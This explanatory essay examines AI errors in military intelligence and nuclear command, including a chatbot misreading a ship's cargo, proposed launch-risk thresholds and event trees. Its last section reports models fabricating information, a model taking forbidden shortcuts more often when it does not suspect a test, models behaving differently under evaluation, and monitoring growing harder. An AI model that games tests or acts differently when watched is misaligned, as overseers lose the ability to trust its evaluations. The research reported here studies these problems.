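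Readers further along the chain are also less likely to spot the error. The analyst knew the answer came from a chatbot, but commanders apparently didn't, because they received it in the usual format. Schuler thinks this made it look like a conventional intelligence product. The mix of public and classified information may also have made the finding look corroborated, although a single chatbot had interpreted both. Lin's imagined chain of command, in which software prepares everything a president sees, has the same weakness on a larger scale.

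The number of people using these tools matters as much as how widely each answer spreads. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised in January 2026 that leading AI models would "very soon" be on all the department's classified and unclassified networks, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). His strategy is to give the models to three million military and civilian personnel. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and CNN found no single standard for verifying their output.

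Suppose each of those three million people asks a chatbot one work question a week, and 1% of the answers are wrong. That makes about 1.6 million wrong answers a year. If one in a million of them led to an armed operation, there would be one or two such operations a year. These rates are all invented, but they show how a chatbot can seem reliable to each person who uses it and still cause a serious incident every year.

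A defender of the ranking could reply that it should apply to decisions instead of tools. Boarding a Chinese ship was obviously dangerous, so commanders should have demanded good evidence, whether it came from a person or a chatbot. That seems right, and it is closer to Scharre's position than the reporter's ranking is, because he objected to AI in the information behind a nuclear decision as well as in the decision itself. But it is hard to put into practice. The analyst chose the tool before commanders had decided to do anything about the ship, and by the time they did, they seem not to have known that AI was involved.

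### How ordinary errors can reach nuclear decisions

A year before CNN's story, Shanahan had argued that the agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches was distracting people from a harder problem. Leaders decide based on what they are told, and much of that information comes from systems that nobody thinks of as nuclear. He wanted governments to examine the AI in conventional weapons, sensors, intelligence systems and computer networks as well as in nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more military systems feed, or could feed, information into them.

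American doctrine leaves the boundary unclear. It lists "situation monitoring" as one of the five functions of nuclear command and control, which includes gathering, assessing and circulating information on emerging nuclear powers. A report of nuclear weapons components on a ship could plausibly count. But the definition also includes "worldwide events of interest", so almost any intelligence could count, and it would be impractical to hold all of it to the standard of a missile warning.

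Shanahan worries most that errors will build on each other. For example, image-recognition software might mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers. An analyst could then ask a chatbot to summarise the day's reports, and the summary might describe the launchers as leaving their base. If a planner uses the summary in a briefing for the president, three people have handled the mistake without looking at the image. The president may not know that the briefing relied on AI. Shanahan thinks chatbots may be a more immediate danger than their distance from nuclear weapons suggests, because staff can use them for routine work whose results later end up in nuclear planning.

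The launcher example is awkward for Scharre, who approved of using software to identify mobile launchers. People can count the software's mistakes, but those mistakes could still do serious harm. Shanahan points out that even accurate tracking could be dangerous. If one country can reliably find another's submarines and mobile launchers, the other may fear losing its ability to retaliate, which gives both sides more reason to strike first. Software that only seemed to find these weapons could also tempt a country to strike first, and the attacker would discover the error too late.

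An ordinary error could also lead to nuclear danger even if no one passed it to a nuclear commander. If troops had boarded the ship and a fight had followed, officers watching for missiles would have had good reason to take any alarm more seriously, because a larger share of alarms are real when an attack is more likely. A chatbot's mistake about cargo could therefore make a false alarm like the one in 1983 much harder to dismiss, even though the warning system hadn't changed.

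Enemies might cause such errors deliberately. Shanahan suggests they could fake recordings of political leaders, or use language models to produce disinformation aimed at the indicators that intelligence agencies watch for signs of attack. An error rate measured in ordinary use would be a poor guide to how often a system fails when someone is trying to fool it.

Some of Shanahan's case is probably out of date. In September 2025 he called language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and they have improved a great deal since. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that newer models are less likely to make things up, though they still make mistakes. Better models would not solve the problem of hidden use, and could make it worse if people check their output less.

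The ship incident is good evidence for the first half of Shanahan's argument, because a chatbot's error got into a normal-looking report and commanders acted on it. It is weaker evidence for the second half, because nobody has reported that either country changed the readiness of its nuclear forces. Shanahan also gives no example of a conventional AI error that reached a nuclear decision.

### Whether the check worked

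The episode can be viewed more calmly, because somebody checked the report and stopped the operation before anyone boarded. The Maritime Executive concluded that the mistake was "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught it in time.

Analysts also made bad mistakes long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship, but inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had misidentified the building. That was far worse than a mistaken boarding would probably have been. Both errors caused a diplomatic row, but neither started a war.

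These precedents make "almost started a war" sound exaggerated. Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, boarding the ship would have had to lead to a fight, the fight to a war, and the war to the use of nuclear weapons. If each step had a one-in-ten chance, the risk of nuclear war would be one in 1,000. These are guesses, and the true risk could easily be ten times higher or lower. But one in 1,000 is a large risk to take because of a misread manifest, about a ninth of Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the annual risk of accidental war between the United States and Russia.

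Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, accepts part of the calmer view. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Bad officers have never questioned where their data came from or briefed colleagues on the uncertainty. She thinks AI makes this worse by making it easier to feel confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it. Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias, which fits the facts, but neither Keating nor Schneider has inside knowledge of what the analyst was thinking.

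Nobody seems to have published how often analysts misidentify cargo with AI or without it, and both rates are needed to tell whether AI has made such mistakes more common. The Maritime Executive says CNN's sources knew of comparable errors before this one, but doesn't say how many there were or how far they got.

The successful check is also weak evidence that the next one will succeed, since a check that catches only half of such errors would have had an even chance of catching this one. People had already missed the mistake twice, when the analyst accepted the chatbot's answer and when commanders began to plan. The late catch reflects well on the military's procedures if the review was required before any boarding, but it was luck if someone just happened to be curious.

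Officials also had more time than they would in a missile attack, because a cargo ship is slow. At 15 knots it covers about 400 miles a day, so commanders can often wait a few hours for someone to read the original intelligence. During NORAD's false alarms, officers had only minutes, and they managed because they could compare the warnings with data directly from the sensors. A president with the same few minutes and only a finished summary could not make that comparison.

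## Proposed limits on AI error in nuclear command

The United States has had numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation of a nuclear warhead since 1968. No government has published similar limits for errors in the information a president sees before deciding to use a nuclear weapon. People proposing rules for AI in nuclear command have mostly asked for a promise that a human will stay in control, although some now want a numerical limit as well.

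### What the 1968 limits cover

Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes early attempts to decide what risk of an accidental nuclear explosion the American public would accept. One Pentagon study assumed that people would tolerate such explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a maximum annual risk of one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for the less powerful atomic bombs. By the late 1960s officials were using several such figures, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a weapon's lifetime.

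Meanwhile, accidents with nuclear weapons were getting worse. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs. The fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented a nuclear explosion. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons then crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in January 1968, scattering radioactive material.

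Two months after the Greenland crash, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set the present limits in a letter reproduced in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012). The chance of an accidental detonation must not exceed one in a billion per warhead lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. If 4,000 warheads were each exactly at the first limit, the chance of an accidental detonation over their lifetimes would be about one in 250,000.

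The accident record can't show that warheads meet these limits. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the 3/*n* rule used for Waymo's miles, that rules out only a risk above about 9% per accident. The 9% bound should be higher, because some early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear cores.

Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of the whole weapon, therefore divided the problem into parts they could test. They first burned and crushed components, and learned that circuit boards could melt and form unintended connections. Newer warheads have barriers and locks that keep stray electricity away from the detonators, along with parts that fail early in a fire and leave the weapon unable to detonate. Two safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents can together meet the one-in-a-million limit,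 and about 3,000 tests of each system without a failure would support its one-in-1,000 rate. But Weaver warns that the systems must fail independently, which gets harder to ensure as a design becomes more complicated.

Walske's limits cover faulty components before the warhead receives its *pre-arm signal*, an early step in a deliberate launch. If a president orders an attack because of a false warning, the crews will send the correct signals and the warhead will explode as designed, so the launch will not break either limit.

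The Department of Defense's broader manual on nuclear weapon safety, *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), requires measures to prevent inadvertent launches, as well as deliberate launches not directed by a "competent authority". The second requirement doesn't cover a launch ordered by a president who has been misled, because that president is still a competent authority. Neither requirement sets a maximum probability. An older department manual set numerical criteria only for the design of the weapons themselves.

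### Promises to keep a human in control

Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, suggested in 2021 that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, he recalls that people at the Pentagon found the suggestion weird because nobody would let AI do that. But the promise went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy. The review commits the United States to keeping "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

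Britain and France adopted similar commitments that year. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that the three countries also submitted a joint document on human control to a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had previously resisted making any such public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Pranay Vaddi, then the White House's senior director for arms control, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement. But the two governments had put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting, which he considered a win by the standards of nuclear diplomacy with China.

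The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American commitment in the 2022 review also covers the actions that inform that decision. In Lin's imagined chain of command, software does all the analysis and a president approves the result. This arrangement would satisfy the Lima statement but probably violate the American commitment, because no human would be in the loop while the software prepared the recommendation.

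In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. A stricter bill from 2023, which would have barred federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous AI, did not become law.

President Trump's talks with Xi produced less in writing. After their September 2026 summit in Washington, China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but no promise of human control. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve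 humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

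The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who noted that four of the five main nuclear powers (all but Russia) had made written promises of human control but had not agreed what it means in practice. Vaddi describes a possible future war in which a president might approve "option 1A" and autonomous weapons might then find and attack all its targets, so a human would have made only the first decision.

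The promises are still useful because they rule out machines that launch weapons on their own, at least in countries that keep their word, and might make rivals a little less likely to assume such machines exist. But humans were also in control during every false alarm from 1979 to 1983. A human check reduces the risk only if the person catches the error, and none of these promises sets a minimum rate for catching errors.

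### A maximum risk of accidental launch

Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan, both at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, propose that countries keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below a set limit, for instance one in 10 million per year. The limit would apply whatever mixture of people, old computers and AI a country used.

The proposed limits are modeled on the regulation of nuclear power stations. American regulators once mainly required specific safety features, such as backup cooling systems, without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, investigators recommended more such work. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation.

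This approach lets an operator choose how to meet the limit. The commission compares it to a rule that a skydiver's parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. Saltini and Pan think this flexibility suits nuclear command, because countries will use AI in different ways and a list of forbidden designs would soon be out of date.

The proposed launch threshold is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, but it applies per country, while the benchmark applies per reactor. A country with 100 reactors that each just met the benchmark could expect a large release about once in 10,000 years. If each of the nine countries with nuclear weapons just met the launch threshold, the world could expect an accidental launch about once in 1.1 million years.

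An older criterion, from a 1957 Sandia report, is that accidental nuclear explosions should not be expected to kill more Americans than natural disasters do. Martin Hellman applied it to full-scale nuclear war in a post for the Federation of American Scientists and calculated that such a war would have to be rarer than once in 200,000 years. Saltini and Pan's figure is 50 times stricter, but it covers any accidental launch, including one that doesn't lead to full-scale war.

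Present systems may fall far short of both standards. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the chance of an accidental war between the United States and Russia is 0.9% per year, which is 90,000 times Saltini and Pan's threshold. The estimates are very uncertain, but even the low end of their range is 2,000 times the threshold.

The threshold conflicts with Saltini and Pan's broader goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war. Suppose an AI system cut the yearly risk from 0.9% to 0.45%. It would meet the goal, but the remaining risk would be 45,000 times the threshold. A country that took the threshold literally would have to reject the safer system along with the one it replaced. Comparing a new system with the existing one seems more useful for deciding whether to install it, while the threshold shows how much risk would remain afterwards.

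### An event tree for a false warning

To estimate the risk, Saltini and Pan suggest an *event tree*, which starts with one fault and follows what could happen next. Their example begins with AI software "hallucinating", or reporting a threat that doesn't exist. Backup systems might correct the error automatically, or operators might catch it by checking the original sensor data. If both fail, the false threat reaches the people who prepare strike recommendations.

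Saltini and Pan give no probabilities, so every number in this table is invented. The table also adds a last step, in which leaders decide whether to launch.

| Step | Safeguards fail independently | Safeguards share the same bad data |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports a false threat | Once in 10 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Backup systems miss the error | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Operators miss the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
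| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Risk of accidental launch per year | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 80,000 |

In the first column, the risk is half the proposed threshold (10 × 1,000 × 100 × 20 = 20 million). The second column assumes that one false threat in 100 comes from bad data that the backup systems and operators also use, so they tend to confirm the error. An unanswered radio query similarly seemed to confirm the Patriot crew's false target. These rare cases raise the total risk to about 125 times the threshold.

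Improving the backup systems' software would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared data. Giving the operators a separate data source would help much more. If they then missed only one shared-data error in 100, the total risk would fall to about one in 3.3 million per year, still three times the threshold. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) likewise recommends that militaries avoid a single vulnerability shared across their AI systems.

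With the other numbers unchanged, the system would meet the threshold only if shared bad data caused no more than about one false threat in 25,000. At one false threat every ten years, that is one such case every 250,000 years. Nobody could measure a rate that low by waiting for cases. This tree also covers only one kind of fault, but the threshold applies to the total from all kinds. Ten different faults, each with a risk of one in 20 million, would together pose five times the risk it allows.

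### Whether anyone could show that a country meets the limit

By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that the risk of one is below one in 10 million per year. At the same confidence level, the 81 years since 1945 show only that the risk is below about 3.7% per year, assuming the warning systems of every decade can be treated as the same system.

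A country would therefore have to rely on the event tree, as warhead engineers rely on their separate safety systems. Engineers can test a lock in a furnace thousands of times, but no one can test a president in thousands of real nuclear crises, and a president who knows that a crisis is an exercise may behave differently. The last row of safeguards in the tree is therefore probably the hardest to measure, and any error there carries through to the final estimate. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX similarly depended on an assumption about how pilots would react.

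Saltini and Pan accept much of this. They say such methods struggle with human and organisational failures, and they would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation showed. They also admit that countries may find it "infeasible to confidently quantify the risks", or may find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Perfect Record* adds that risk assessments are subjective and that it is hard to consider every way a system might fail.

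Saltini and Pan think trying to calculate the risk would be worthwhile even if it failed, because it would show that a promise of human control is inadequate. This argument is only partly convincing, since failing to calculate a risk doesn't show that the risk is high. But drawing the tree could still reveal that two safeguards use the same data, which a country can fix without knowing any of the probabilities.

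A threshold would also be hard to enforce between rivals. Saltini and Pan object that a promise of human control is hard to verify, but a probability is no easier to check. To show China that it met the limit, the United States would have to reveal how its warning systems work and where they are likely to fail, which an attacker would want to know.

### Safety reviews and lists of permitted uses

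A less demanding proposal is the *fail-safe review*, an independent, periodic examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed country should conduct new reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems would behave largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Williams doubts that either assumption still holds.

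Williams also thinks that human control is not a sufficient test, because AI already supports intelligence analysis and targeting, and people may depend on it to keep up. Good reviewers could discover such dependence without estimating its probability, and might also have questioned NORAD's practice of testing its lines with messages that looked like attack warnings. But if the goal is to make a system "as safe as possible," reviewers have no threshold for calling it too dangerous to use.

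Another approach sorts the uses of AI by how close they are to the launch decision. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop saw little risk in maintenance and logistics, and much more in war planning, targeting and advice to leaders. An AI tool that predicts when a missile part will wear out can be wrong without misleading a president, and a mechanic can check the prediction by inspecting the part.

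Uses of AI that fall between the extremes are harder to sort by risk. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, rated decision-support tools as relatively low risk, but four years later the workshop put them among the higher risks. The workshop also listed early warning among the lower-stakes uses, at least for older software that combines data using fixed rules. Yet early-warning systems running conventional software produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

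Distance alone is a poor guide, as the report about the Chinese ship's cargo showed. A better test is the workshop's distinction between outputs that people can check without time pressure and those meant to support a rapid decision. By that test, a chatbot's summary of a cargo manifest is fairly safe if someone must read the manifest before acting, but dangerous if nobody will. According to the workshop's summary, the United States had no agreed measures for making such judgments or for comparing AI with simpler ways to get the same benefit.

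### The case for more automation

Strict limits could also keep out software that would make nuclear war less likely. McGuire calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning enormously. Vaddi, like Mineiro, hopes it could give a president more time. He adds that better tracking might let conventional weapons destroy some targets now reserved for nuclear ones, so a country could need fewer warheads.

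The workshop's participants were less sure about the extra time. Faster analysis might encourage leaders on both sides to decide faster, which would use up the time saved. A country can also gain time without AI, for instance by planning to wait for actual explosions before retaliating, as Podvig says the Soviet Union did.

Some people would automate much more. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a "dead hand", a system that ensures retaliation even if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter. If it detected a nuclear attack and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, so a human still decided whether to launch. A dead hand might reduce the danger from false alarms, because leaders who are sure of retaliation have less reason to launch before they are certain of an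 attack. But it would add a new way for an error to cause a launch.

Automation might serve aggression as well as defence. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when the victim can retaliate, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If a machine would carry it out automatically, the threat no longer depends on a leader's willingness to act.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment that tested this idea on British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it and were more willing to back down.

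Schwartz and Horowitz present this result as a warning and call such systems incredibly dangerous. The result is more relevant because the survey included members of parliament as well as the public, but answering questions about an imaginary invasion is very different from abandoning an ally. The respondents could also assume that the threat was automated, while a real government would have to decide whether Russia had built the machine or was bluffing.

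The experiment still exposes a problem for every proposed limit. An automated threat is persuasive because nobody can stop it, but making it unstoppable means removing the people who might catch a mistake. Without the operators and leaders in the first event tree, the yearly risk of an accidental launch rises from one in 20 million to one in 10,000. A government that wanted to frighten its enemies might accept that increase, or even publicize it.

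## Why tolerance for error differs between the cases

Saltini and Pan propose keeping the yearly risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million, which is far stricter than anything people ask of cars. The number of people a nuclear war could kill must explain part of the difference, but the fields differ in other ways too.

| | Driverless taxis | Airliners | Patriot in Iraq | Target selection | Nuclear warning |
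|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | Mile | Flight hour | Engagement | Name on Lavender's list | Year |
| Observed error rate | 0.67 injury crashes per million (Waymo) | 1 to 2 crashes per million (737 MAX before its grounding) | 2 in 11 | About 1 in 10, by anonymous officers' account | About 98 possible threats, none an attack (1979–80) |
| Stated limit | None | 1 in a billion for each catastrophic failure condition | None published | None | None, though Saltini and Pan propose one |
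| Human benchmark | 3.77 injury crashes per million | None | None | None published | None |
| Worst outcome | A crash with several deaths | A crash with hundreds of deaths | The loss of a friendly aircraft and its crew | The destruction of a building full of civilians | Nuclear war |
| Do tests resemble use? | Yes, until the software changes | Partly | Partly | Partly | For false alarms, but not for attacks |
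| Can people stop an error? | Rarely | Sometimes, if the pilots react in time | Within about a minute | Yes, if somebody checks first | Within minutes |
| Can people learn from it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they investigate | From a false alarm, but hardly from a war |
| Who bears the risk? | Passengers and everybody else on the road | Passengers and crew | Allied aircrew | People near the target | Nearly everybody |

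Ranking these error rates would be misleading because a mile, an engagement and a year are very different amounts of exposure. Driving is the only field here with a usable human benchmark. A regulator can approve a driverless taxi if it crashes less often than a human driver would, without deciding how many deaths are acceptable. Nobody can make that comparison for nuclear command, because nobody knows the error rate of the people and computers already doing the job.

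### How much severity explains

The simplest way to account for severity is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do, which gives the *expected loss*. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. The toll has changed little since. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, a separate series, put it at 18,460 for the first half of 2026.

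Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people. It would match the road toll in expected deaths if its yearly probability were about one in 2,700:

36,640 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.00037

At Saltini and Pan's limit, the expected loss would be only 10 deaths a year (100 million ÷ 10 million), so their limit is about 3,700 times as strict as one based on severity alone. Even if a war killed five billion people, the limit would allow 500 expected deaths a year, about a seventieth of the road toll.

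An annual risk of one in 2,700 would still be unacceptable. It would mean a 3.6% chance of nuclear war over a century, without a benefit like the transport Americans get in return for the risk of driving. The present risk may also be much higher. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of 0.9% a year implies 900,000 expected deaths a year, about 25 times the American road toll.

Severity matters less when someone is choosing between two systems. If new software halved the risk of accidental war, it would be the better choice whether the war would kill a thousand people or a billion, because expected deaths would halve either way. A larger death toll is mainly a reason to be surer that the software halves the risk.

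### Risks that people don't choose

The engineer Chauncey Starr offered another explanation in 1969. He estimated from accident records that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Dividing the road toll by 1,000 gives about 37 expected deaths a year. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would have the same expected toll if its yearly probability were one in 2.7 million. That probability is within a factor of four of Saltini and Pan's limit, so Starr's ratio would account for nearly the whole gap.

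The ratio between the risks people accept in voluntary and involuntary activities is very unreliable. Starr had reported that acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of an activity's benefit. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to his data and found a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones, but the involuntary curve was based on only three activities. The two curves crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the level of benefit at which it was measured. Otway and Cohen called any such ratio speculative.

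Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Accident records show only the actual risks, but people decide based on the risks they perceive. Starr included caveats himself, which later writers often dropped.

Another problem with using Starr's ratio here is that he classed motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, so the ratio gives no reason to treat nuclear command more strictly than driving. His classification may look odd, since a taxi passenger chooses the ride, but it makes more sense for people like Elaine Herzberg, who never agreed to take part in Uber's tests.

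Otway and Cohen acknowledged that whether people accept a risk depends partly on whether they can control or avoid it. Someone who dislikes driverless taxis can campaign to keep them out of the city. A farmer in a neutral country has no say over American or Russian warning software, which seems a good reason for a stricter standard, though not for any particular error rate.

### Disasters that kill many people at once

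People may also care more about one accident with 100 deaths than about 100 accidents with one death each. Analysts have tried to capture this by counting an accident that kills *N* people as *N*^α, with α above 1. To make a one-in-10-million chance of nuclear war count as much as the American road toll, α would have to be about 1.445:

10⁻⁷ × (10⁸)^1.445 ≈ 36,000

But with that exponent, an air crash that killed 100 people would count as much as nearly 800 separate deaths. An official who accepted this weighting would have to let hundreds of people die on the roads to prevent one such crash, which is hard to defend.

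*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, a 1984 paper by Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, argues that no formula based only on the number of deaths can capture an accident's impact on society, partly because people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. Herzberg's death, for example, was one of tens of thousands of road deaths that year, but it stopped Uber's testing for nine months because it raised doubts about every car running the same software.

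Counting future generations could make the loss from nuclear war far larger. At Saltini and Pan's limit, nuclear war would match the road toll only if it caused the loss of about 366 billion lives. If it had a 1% chance of ending humanity, the lost future would have to contain about 37 trillion people to reach that figure, or about 280,000 years of births at roughly today's rate of 130 million a year. Our species has already lasted about that long, so the figure isn't absurd. But the 1% is a guess, and many people deny that someone who is never born loses anything. The argument also has no natural stopping point, since a longer future would justify an even stricter limit.

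### Learning from the first accident

A better explanation, which requires no special view of mass death, is that engineers can usually correct a fault after it does some damage. If they remove a hidden fault after it causes one disaster, the total loss is that disaster, which for a taxi fleet might be a single death. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after two crashes had killed 346 people, but the FAA had estimated about 15 more crashes without a fix. An accidental nuclear war could kill 100 million people before anyone had a chance to learn from the fault and correct it.

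Nuclear command does allow some learning from failure, because false alarms are also failures. NORAD stopped sending test messages that looked like attack warnings after a faulty chip made them show 2,020 incoming missiles. However, people can learn from a false alarm only about a fault that somebody caught.

Doubt about the error rate itself adds to the risk, as it does for a newly certified airliner. Suppose analysts calculate a launch risk of one in 10 million a year, but there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something and the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, and the expected loss is about 1,000 deaths a year instead of 10. Lowering the calculated risk to one in 100 million would barely change the expected loss. This supports Scharre's caution, but it is a reason to demand better evidence for the estimate rather than a lower estimate.

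### Scharre's premises against the cases

Scharre's claim that humans are terrible drivers is true if you count total deaths, but it is misleading about the risk of any given mile. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025. The LessWrong post *Humans are very reliable agents* assumes 100 decisions a mile and one death per 100 million miles, which comes to one fatal decision in 10 billion. Commenters objected that drivers can correct most wrong decisions with a later one, and that engineers have spent a century designing roads around human mistakes. Both objections are fair, so the exact figure means little. But human driving is still a harder standard to beat than Scharre implied, which makes Waymo's record on injuries more impressive.

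The strongest argument for treating the cases differently is that cars can be tested where they will operate, although this is a difference of degree. Boeing's simulations left out the alarms that the 737 MAX pilots faced, and exercises with the Patriot missile system revealed the kind of mistake it later made but not how often it would happen. Nuclear warning software uses the same satellites and radars every day that it would rely on in an attack, so its operators can count false alarms in real use, but they can't observe how the software or they themselves would perform in an attack.

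Scharre also thought that some accidents were probably unavoidable on the way to safe cars. That is generous to the companies, since Uber could have prevented Herzberg's death by supervising its operator. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes two people who use medical trials to consider whether safer cars would justify such accidents. A neurosurgeon notes that researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. The other, who has written a book on driverless cars, replies, in effect, that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths.

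Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that a trial should be judged by whether more people die with the treatment than without it. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers in this way, but nuclear command has no control group, and the result that would justify stopping a trial is the same one that nuclear command is meant to prevent.

The lack of training data is a serious objection to software that predicts a surprise attack, but only a minor one to software that classifies an object in flight. Scharre made roughly the same distinction.

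He was less persuasive in calling brittleness "a unique feature of AI", since ordinary software also failed this way in Petrov's satellite system and the 737 MAX. New situations are a problem for most automation, though the problem is worse when engineers can't predict how a program will respond.

There is good evidence for over-trust, including the Tesla drivers who never braked and, apparently, the commanders who planned to board a Chinese ship. Training may help. The *Vincennes* crew made the opposite mistake when they rejected a correct identification.

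### Whether newer models change the argument

AI has improved a lot since the debate, and Scharre's flat claim that it can't respond to novel conditions is out of date. Developers now use frontier models as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy. These models may also be getting more trustworthy. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

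Scharre also worried that nobody understands the technology and that advanced models sometimes deceive their users. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of models fabricating information. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company doubted the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

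Supervision may be getting harder at the same time. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by the institute's researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes a trade-off in which models may be safer but are harder to monitor.

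Scharre told the CSIS audience that truly explainable AI would make a major difference. He contrasted neural networks with the software in the 737 MAX, where engineers could trace the failure through the code afterwards. In nuclear command, even that kind of explanation would come too late, because people need it before they act on the output.

Test results are also harder to interpret if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a statement that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. A tester who saw only the second result would have underestimated the first rate by a factor of about five. The previous version's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*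 (peralice, 2026) calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. The rate rose if the stated purpose was right and fell if it was wrong.

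A test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, and nobody can apply a standard correction. This matters for a language model that summarises intelligence or advises commanders, because its developers could test it only in invented crises, and it might then mistake a real crisis for another exercise. The reverse happened in November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed an exercise as a real attack. A small program that classifies heat signals is much less likely to have this problem, because it does not represent the difference between a test and real use.

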